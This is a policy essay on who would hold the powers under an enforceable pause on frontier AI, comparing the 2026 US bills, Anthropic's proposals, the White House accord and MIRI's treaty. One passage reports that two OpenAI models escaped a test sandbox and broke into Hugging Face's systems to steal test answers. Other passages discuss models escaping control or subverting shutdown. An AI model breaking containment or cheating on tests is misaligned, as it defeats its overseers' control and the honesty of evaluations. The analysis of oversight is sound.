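# Who would control an enforceable pause on AI development, and how that control could be abused or checked

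## What an enforceable pause is and what powers it creates

An enforceable pause on AI development is a legal halt or limit on developing more capable AI, backed by inspection and penalties. Most proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many aim to prevent or delay superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Whoever runs the pause decides which projects it covers, who gets an exception, who must admit inspectors, and when development may resume.

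As of early December 2026, the US Congress had passed no such law. President Trump and the heads of the largest American AI companies signed an accord on AI regulation in September, but it is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### Slowdowns, licences and pauses

People use "pause" for arrangements that differ in who can refuse permission. In a voluntary slowdown, companies hold back by choice and can change their minds. For example, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, temporarily stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September 2026. *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, says that this put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and that they often make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep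 to comparable standards. A joint slowdown can also be voluntary. A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asked all frontier laboratories to negotiate a common pacing agreement that third parties could verify. Those third parties could report that a company had broken the agreement, but they could not make it stop.

Under a licensing regime, developers need a licence before they train or release the AI models that the law covers, and those who get one can continue their work. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, moved towards this position in June 2026 when he called for mandatory testing, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

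An enforceable pause stops the forbidden work for everyone by default, and anyone who wants to continue needs an exemption, which permits a named body or activity despite the pause. The same law can begin with a pause and then move to licensing. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would halt advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and developers would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A drafter who intends a short pause may therefore create a permanent licensing agency.

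### Why people propose a pause

The main reason for a pause is fear of losing control of AI systems. An automated training process shapes a modern model's behaviour by setting billions of numerical weights, and nobody can reliably tell from those weights what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers study the dangers of advanced AI, published a model treaty for a worldwide halt on progress towards superintelligence. The paper, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, notes that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, and treats even that as unacceptable. Experts disagree about the risk. In a 2023 survey cited in the paper, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per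 cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, so most gave a lower figure.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did so to steal the answers to the test they were taking. The economic damage was small. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that a more capable but equally misaligned group of AI agents could do catastrophic damage, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. This forecast comes from the head of a rival company, Anthropic, though he added that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents.

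Another reason for a pause is that people could misuse more capable models to mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and governments could use them for mass surveillance. Halting new capabilities would only partly help, because existing models would stay in use.

The most recent reason is that AI now speeds up AI research, which could leave people less time to notice and correct a dangerous design. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. It also describes a repeated test in which a model rewrites the code that trains a small AI model to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. However, the test has a fixed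 goal and a clear score, and Anthropic says its models still lagged well behind people at choosing which goals to pursue.

### From an open letter to the companies' own calls

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The letter, which has almost 32,000 signatures, called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly.

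Few people defended the six-month version for long. Later in 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing, and the organisers found nobody to argue for it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. Critics said that chips would keep improving during the six months, so companies would leap ahead when the pause ended. Some participants preferred to wait and pause just before AI became dangerous. Others wanted a pause that would last until a regulator was ready, a total stop, or no pause at all. Whoever is in charge would have to make quite different judgements under these designs, because it is easier to tell whether a regulator is operating than whether AI is about to become dangerous.

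Advocates then began to write legal texts. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains draft wording for a worldwide moratorium, with principles taken from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. The statement now has more than 134,000 signatures. MIRI published its treaty in November 2025.

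In 2026 company leaders took up part of the argument. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that on June 4 Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. According to Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development*, the company said that a meaningful pause would need rules on what triggers it, what lifts it and who oversees it, and that one company pausing alone would mainly change who leads the field. In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause later, not to pause now.

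By September the language was stronger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The article also reported the Trump administration's objection, made by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that the United States cannot pause because China will not, and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

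Company leaders and campaigners still want different things. "Pacing", as Amodei uses the word, allows training to continue while companies take time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirm that they have. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Irreplaceable, an advocacy group that launched its campaign in early December, wants all frontier development to halt. Yet in the November essay Amodei also asked for the US government to have authority to halt development temporarily, as The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’*. A government that can stop one company's model already has much of what it would need to stop everyone's, so the milder proposals also raise the question of who controls that power.

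### Why enforcement runs through chips and data centres

A ban on training powerful models would mean little if anyone could break it undetected. Chips are much harder to hide than code and ideas, which are easy to copy and send across borders. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, comes from specialised processors. A frontier developer needs thousands of them, usually in large data centres that draw a great deal of electricity. By Scher and colleagues' figures, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a thousand would cost more than $30 million, excluding the building and power. The supply chain is also concentrated, so an authority can follow chips from the factory to the buyer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) identifies chip fabrication, distribution and user access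 as the points where governments could step in.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. It is useful for drafting rules because developers can estimate a run's compute before training starts. Tests for dangerous capabilities can't be run until there is a model to test, and they may miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. Training compute is the total arithmetic in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP is easily confused with FLOPS, the number of operations a machine performs per second. A cluster running at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPS would complete a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, if every chip worked at full speed.

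The weakness of a compute limit is that compute only indirectly measures what a model can do. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so a fixed limit allows more capable models every year. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel lower the limit regularly. Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research on algorithms, which would require the authority to monitor researchers as well as chips. If training a dangerous model ever became possible on a laptop, as several participants in the 2023 debate expected, enforcement would have to cover ordinary computers. A long pause is therefore likely to need more intrusive powers than a short one.

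### Five powers and one company

Al Ramiah and colleagues divide the work of running a pause into governance, enforcement and verification, and compare it to taxation: the tax code defines taxable income, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors check the accounts afterwards. Dividing the work further into five powers makes it easier to see where abuse could occur: the powers to define what is covered, to approve, to monitor, to punish and to end the restrictions. As an example, an invented company called Larkfield has rented a data centre and wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its last one.

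Someone must first define which training runs the law covers. If the limit is just above the size of Larkfield's planned run, Larkfield can start immediately while a rival planning a slightly larger run must wait. If Larkfield splits its work into two smaller runs, someone must also decide whether the law counts them as one. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, predicted that laboratories would exploit loopholes in whatever definition of a frontier model the law adopted.

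If the law does cover the run, Larkfield needs approval. An official can grant it, refuse it, attach conditions or exempt the company. Delay can hurt nearly as much as refusal. When Anthropic put off training a new model by at least six weeks, Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times. If an official leaves Larkfield's application unanswered for a few months, the company could lose its place in the market without ever receiving a reason that a court could examine.

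After approval, inspectors monitor Larkfield by counting its chips, checking what runs on them and perhaps interviewing staff. They learn how Larkfield trains its models, which its competitors and several foreign governments would like to know. Scher and colleagues list the leaking of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own proposal.

Suppose the inspectors find a run that Larkfield never reported. Someone must then choose whether to issue a warning, fine the company, seize its chips or prosecute. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. When penalties are this severe, an official's private threat may be enough to change what a company does, without a judge ever hearing of it.

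Larkfield may also obey every rule and still wait years for somebody to declare that the restrictions can end. The 2025 statement on superintelligence sets two conditions, scientific consensus and public support, but does not name anyone to judge whether they have been met. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett pointed to temporary moratoria that became permanent, including the ban on above-ground nuclear tests. It is just as possible that officials will lift a pause too early under pressure from companies or the stock market.

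A law can divide these powers. A legislature might write the definitions, while an agency issues the licences and the courts impose the penalties. An agency with all five powers could write the definition to cover Larkfield, refuse it a licence, search its offices, fine it and leave the restrictions in place indefinitely.

### Three worries about who holds the powers

That last situation is usually called concentration of power, meaning that a few people or bodies can make decisions that others cannot contest or reverse. The term covers three separate worries, though critics of a pause often raise them as a single objection.

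One risk is regulatory capture, in which companies steer a regulator toward their own interests and away from the public's. Established companies might welcome costly licences that keep out newcomers such as Larkfield. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and observed that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing the race down. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture. Part of his answer is that Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators before any law required it. A proposal that serves a company's interests can still be right, but the self-interest is a reason to ask who else helped shape the details. Companies can also steer a regulator by weakening its rules.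 Axios reported that Alex Bores, a member of the New York Assembly, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory third-party audits.

Another worry is that the government will use the regulator against its opponents. If Larkfield's founder paid for the opposition's election campaign and the company's licence then stalled, it could be hard to tell whether the delay was political. Events in the United States in mid-2026 show why. Over about two months, the Trump administration restricted some frontier models and selectively allowed the release of others, with few rules and little transparency, according to Nolan. Anthropic lost the use of two models for several weeks under export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its models. Nolan reports a security rationale in OpenAI's case and does not report a political motive in either case. But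 when officials publish few rules, a company that suspects a political motive has little to measure their decisions against.

The remaining worry is that a few countries will control everyone else. MIRI's treaty would begin with the United States and China in charge, and MIRI concedes that it "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", though it thinks the present course carries more. In the 2023 debate, Belrose argued that a treaty strict enough to work would require some degree of global tyranny. David Manheim, who favours regulation, replied that most treaties do some good and that none had led to tyranny so far. Astral Codex Ten dismissed the danger, arguing that global treaties usually fail by going unsigned or unenforced. That may well be right, but it doesn't address the risk from a treaty that is signed and enforced.

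Some advocates of delay share the concern about concentrated power. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, has a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A law that tries to do both can reduce one risk while increasing another. If Larkfield's regulator recruits its experts from the large laboratories, it relies less on politicians' judgement and more on that of Larkfield's biggest competitors. If a minister can overrule those experts, the competitors lose some influence, but the minister gains a way to punish Larkfield's founder.

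## Who would hold those powers under the American proposals of 2026

Whether Larkfield has more to fear from a minister or from its competitors depends on how legislators write the law. American politicians and companies put forward at least six plans for controlling frontier AI in 2026. The power to stop a model would belong to the head of a new department under one plan, the Secretary of Commerce under another and a federal judge under a third. The accord that several large companies have signed leaves the decision to each company.

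### Four questions to ask of a draft

A reader can find out where a draft puts power by asking four questions about each of the five powers: who holds it, who appoints that person, who can overrule them, and what happens if they do nothing.

A bill's provisions on who would hold these powers may be far apart in the text. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most capable AI models, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce to write most of the detailed rules. Under the bill's list of definitions, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official. Appointments matter because whoever appoints an official can often dismiss them too. A board of independent experts may have little influence if the official it advises chooses the members and can ignore their advice.

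A court's power to overrule an agency depends on how it would review the agency's decision, as well as whether it could. If judges defer to the agency, a company has to show that the agency acted unreasonably, whereas if they decide the matter afresh, the agency has to persuade them that it was right. The court's speed also matters, because winning after two years would be worth little to Larkfield.

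Inaction is the easiest of the four to overlook. In June OpenAI proposed requiring developers to submit frontier models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, for evaluation before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) notes that CAISI could not block a release, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A president who disliked the tests could therefore defeat them without changing the law, by leaving CAISI with too few staff to finish them on time. If the law instead treated a missed deadline as a refusal, the same shortage would block every new model.

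Marking each "may" and "shall" in a proposal also helps show which actions an official can be forced to take. A company can usually sue if an official "shall" publish rules within 180 days and misses the deadline, but it is much harder to force an official to suspend a dangerous model when the law says only that the official "may" suspend it.

### Powers that officials already have

The federal government can already stop a model, although Congress has passed no law for that purpose. The export controls already described led Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models on June 12. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30 and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, called this use of the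 power ad hoc and said that a formal mechanism, which a company could quickly challenge in court, would be much better. To judge a new blocking power fairly, we should therefore compare it with the improvised one that officials used in June.

Several states also have laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes them as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, whose analysis runs to June 2026, found that more demanding state bills have failed, while modest ones that match what companies already do have become law.

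State governments can also seek a pause through the courts. Eight states that are suing OpenAI have asked for an order against any further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards, thezvi reports. If a judge granted the request, a court would impose a pause on one company and decide when its safeguards were adequate, without any legislature having voted for the pause or written the test for ending it.

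### The executive orders and the White House accord

At the start of June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers can decline a review, so the order gives agencies a way to learn about a model before release but no new power to block its release.

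The accord of September 29 is titled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is one page long and asks each company for four layers of control. First, the company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, especially cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keeps them from hacking into other systems. An internal team then checks that these controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks again, and a committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed. Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

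Under the Joint Commitment, each company decides what counts as a problem and whether to release a model that has one. The outside auditor can report a failure to the board committee, but nobody can impose a penalty, and any signatory can stop complying. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei welcomed it but argued that one company breaking its commitments would be enough to endanger the public (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026).

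IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the signatories left open the possibility of legislators later turning the four layers into law. If Congress copied them word for word, companies would be legally required to hire an auditor, but who decides whether to release a model would not change. A second executive order, signed the same day, only requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Trump also said that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. He did not name its members or explain how it would work, so it is not yet clear whether it would hold any of the five powers.

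### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Of the federal proposals, only the bill from Sanders and Casar would start with a general pause. They announced it on September 3 without releasing the full text (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026), so an analysis has to rely on the summary on Sanders's Senate website.

The summary combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on "advanced AI development". Its definition of superintelligence is wider than the usual one, covering any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. Today's best models already match skilled people at many tasks, so a regulator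 who read "broad range" loosely could apply the permanent ban to products already on sale. The summary does not define "advanced AI", so it is unclear who would have to stop during the pause.

A new cabinet-level agency would hold most of the remaining powers. It would write the safety rules and the procedure for reviewing models, monitor frontier systems at every stage, and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. Presidents normally nominate the heads of cabinet departments, the Senate confirms them, and the president can dismiss them. A board of AI experts would give the agency independent scientific advice, but Sanders and Casar do not specify who would choose the experts or whether the agency would have to explain any decision to reject their advice.

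The bill's prison terms and "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company, would apply to anyone who tried to violate or circumvent the pause. A company that split a training run to stay under a limit could therefore be at risk even if its lawyers thought the split was legal. The summary does not mention appeals. Ordinary American law requires a conviction before anyone goes to prison and generally lets companies challenge an agency's rules, but a drafter would want to write both protections into the bill.

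Most importantly, the president could influence how long the pause lasts, though the summary does not mention this power. The pause ends when the agency is "up and running" and has established clear rules. The summary sets no deadline for either, so the pause would continue if the agency did nothing. A president who opposed AI development could prolong the pause by leaving the agency's top post empty, while one who favoured development could end it within months by appointing someone quickly and publishing minimal rules.

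Sources disagree about who could end the pause. MeriTalk reported that it would last until Congress established safety rules, but according to both the summary and the sponsors' announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a federal regulator would establish them. The sponsors' version is more reliable. If MeriTalk were right, ending the pause would take a vote of both houses, and a determined minority in the Senate could keep it in place.

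### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would let companies keep training and releasing models without a licence, but the Secretary of Commerce could stop a particular model in an emergency.

Congress would set the threshold in the law itself, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Under Secretary could raise this threshold but not lower it, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with less compute, only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

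Private evaluators licensed by the Under Secretary would do most of the monitoring. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. Larkfield probably wouldn't meet those thresholds. It would mainly have to publish a report on each new model and notify the government of serious safety incidents.

The emergency power works in stages, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

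1. An evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.
2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. It can halt the development, release or internal use of the model, and it expires after 45 days.
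3. A final order needs a full written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.
4. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal district court in Washington.

Every order must also state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

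These provisions guard thoroughly against a Secretary who acts too readily, but much less against one who does not act at all. The evaluator has to report the danger, but the Secretary only has to consider it. If he decides against an order, the model stays in use, and the bill forbids every other federal official to restrict a model on the same grounds. Congress receives a copy of each order. It receives no such notice of a decision not to issue one, though the required twice-yearly reports on the use of the power might reveal it. The licensing of evaluators has a similar gap. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and if he missed that deadline, companies might have no licensed evaluators to hire.

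Senators are working on their own bill. The negotiators want it to make AI companies legally responsible for taking care to avoid harm, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The News International names the drafters as the Republican leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

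### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework in June, together with an essay by Amodei that compares AI models to aircraft, which cannot carry passengers until a regulator has certified them. The framework would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations (Quartz, 2026), a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Developers would also need annual AI revenue above $500 million, or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, to be covered (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

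A qualified outsider would have to test each covered model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism in the use of this power. He leaves open whether the tester should be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. An agency that both tested and blocked models would hold two of the five powers, and a company that disputed its results might have no independent tests to show a court. Private testers would separate the two powers, but companies could then look for the most lenient tester.

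The June proposal mostly refers to "the government" without naming an office. On October 16, Politico published a more specific draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other federal department or official could suspend one. The bill's damage thresholds match the FRONTIER Act's, at $1 billion or 50 people, but the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

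The judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them or define what makes a model safe. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that these provisions might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, partly because the draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending one.

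Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) called the draft an effort to concentrate regulatory power in one agency. This is partly right, because only Commerce could ask a judge for a suspension. But Commerce could not suspend anything itself, so its power to act would be much weaker than under the FRONTIER Act.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, also thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but he saw a possible reason. In comments quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he wrote that rulemaking and emergency shutdowns are the easiest powers for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes, so someone who distrusted the executive might want to reduce both. Anthropic had grounds for such distrust after the export controls in June. Anthony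 Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said that the power to halt a model should be guarded against abuse, but that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody ever does.

Thezvi replied that officials must be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it later, because some AI accidents could not be undone. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day order comes close to that. It lets an official act within hours and a judge correct a mistake within weeks. That seems the better design for an emergency, provided the court hears cases quickly.

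Anthropic has since told lawmakers that it will rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cimino said the new wording would clarify that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model.

### What Amodei now proposes

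Amodei's two autumn essays go further than the draft bill. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, describes the three steps he proposed in September. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would then try to coordinate worldwide. The evaluators would check whether a company followed its own stated practices and would report incidents, but their tasks did not include stopping a training run. The companies themselves would negotiate the limits, although Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.

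The November essay lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Risk assessments would cover training and internal use as well as public release. InfoCom reports that government agencies or licensed private organisations would run the tests, so Amodei now wants the licences that the October draft left out.

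The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop its successors, which would give researchers time to test the model and improve security, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Anthropic has chosen a 14-day wait for its own models. A fixed wait gives officials little discretion, because it ends whether or not anyone acts, and Larkfield would wait exactly as long as its biggest competitor. Someone would still have to decide which models were powerful enough to trigger the wait.

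A qualified agency could extend the waiting period, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), though The National mentions only the fixed range. An agency that could extend the wait repeatedly could indefinitely stop a company from using its best model for research, while leaving its rivals alone. A drafter who wants to allow extensions should limit how often the agency can use them and require written reasons each time.

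The last principle would create the broadest power. The law would let someone block the training or use of a model whose capabilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. In June Amodei had asked only for power over deployment. Whoever set the limits and judged the safeguards could define the restriction, grant approval and decide when it ended. Amodei calls his essay "an early outline", and in October Cimino said Anthropic was still exploring how the government might adjust the pace of the whole industry.

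Critics noted that it was still unsettled who would decide. Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported the call for audited risk assessments but asked who would audit them and who would decide whether they were good enough. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. Le Pogam also thought the rules would favour established companies, an accusation Axios had expected in June.

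Amodei has moved away from the October draft on the role of states. He now wants federal law mainly to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. This would make it harder for a captured or idle federal regulator to leave a dangerous model unchecked. It could also require a company to satisfy several regulators, any of which could delay it.

### The proposals side by side

The table compares the three draft laws with the Joint Commitment. Where a draft does not cover appointments or appeals, the entry follows ordinary American practice.

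| | Sanders–Casar bill | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposed; announced in September | Proposed; in House committee | Proposed; under revision | Signed; voluntary |
| Who defines what is covered | Congress, then the new agency | Congress; the Under Secretary can raise thresholds | Congress | Each company |
| Who approves | New agency | No prior approval; Commerce Secretary can suspend a model | No prior approval; a judge can suspend a model | Each company |
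| Who monitors | New agency | Private evaluators with a federal licence | Private evaluators who register with Commerce | Company staff, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Who punishes | Courts | Attorney General and participating states, through the courts | A judge, by suspending the model | Nobody |
| Who ends the restrictions | New agency for the pause; only Congress for the ban | Commerce Secretary, or the order expires | The judge | Each company |
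| Who appoints the main decision-maker | President, with Senate approval | President, with Senate approval | President, with Senate approval | The company |
| Who can overrule | Courts and Congress | Courts and Congress | Higher courts and Congress | Nobody outside the company |
| If the decision-maker does nothing | The pause continues | Models stay in use | Models stay in use | Development continues |

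Any bill that has not passed by early January will lapse with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress and may find some Republican support for regulating AI, the Associated Press reports, but Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. A bill passed in 2027 would need his signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Even if Congress overrode his veto, he would choose the first head of the new agency. Under the Sanders–Casar summary, that person could end the pause as soon as the agency had published its rules.

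## Deciding what is covered and when the pause ends

The powers to decide what a pause covers and when it ends are wider than any of the others. Refusing Larkfield a licence affects one company, which can appeal, but an official who cuts the compute threshold to a tenth can bring many developers under the law on the same day, and the change may look like a routine technical adjustment. The end date matters just as much, because the inspections and penalties last as long as the pause does.

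American drafts mostly limit officials' power to change the threshold. The FRONTIER Act lets an official raise its figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but not lower it. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, starts from the same figure. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Larkfield would therefore have plenty of warning of a new limit. However, a joint resolution normally needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature, so an outdated limit could survive for years if either house or the president refused to approve a change.

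Definitions based on capability leave officials more discretion. Sanders and Casar give no compute figure in their summary, and their ban covers systems that match people across a "broad range" of tasks. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) described the ban as covering systems that exceed people across most tasks. A model that equalled skilled people at many tasks but surpassed them at only a few would be banned under the first wording but not the second. Under either wording, whoever chose the test's tasks would largely decide whether a model was banned.

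### The numbers in MIRI's treaty

MIRI's treaty would let one official change the limits immediately. Scher and colleagues propose three main limits:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. For further training of models that existed before the treaty, the limit is 10<sup>23</sup>.
- A developer who wants to use between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP must first submit the code and data and get inspectors' approval.
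- Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s must be in a declared facility, where inspectors can monitor it.

The ban would start at a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that level, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit to leave a margin in case training methods improve.

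The treaty's permanent staff, the Coalition Technical Body, would propose changes to the limits, and any country on the governing council could veto a change. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the staff, the Director-General, could change a limit at once. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This emergency power would cover the training thresholds, the size of chip clusters and the boundaries of permitted research.

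A 30-day limit is a sensible check on an official who has to act quickly, but the draft does not stop the Director-General from issuing the same change again on day 31. Even one order could disrupt work that was already approved. Suppose Larkfield is halfway through an approved run of 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP when the Director-General lowers the ban's threshold to 10<sup>23</sup>. Larkfield has to stop, and it loses a month even if the council later rejects the change. If it carries on, it falls under the treaty's presumption that any unauthorised development above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A drafter could require council approval for repeat orders and let approved runs finish unless the emergency concerns those runs.

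### How long the limits would hold

The limits on training and on chips are meant to work together. An H100 can perform 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second in a common number format called FP16. Sixteen of them, working at a realistic 50 per cent of full speed, perform about 7.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> per second. They would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about 15 days but would need about four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Scher and colleagues get two years, because they assume a less precise format in which the chips run twice as fast. Either way, someone with 16 unmonitored chips could break the ban only by running them continuously for years.

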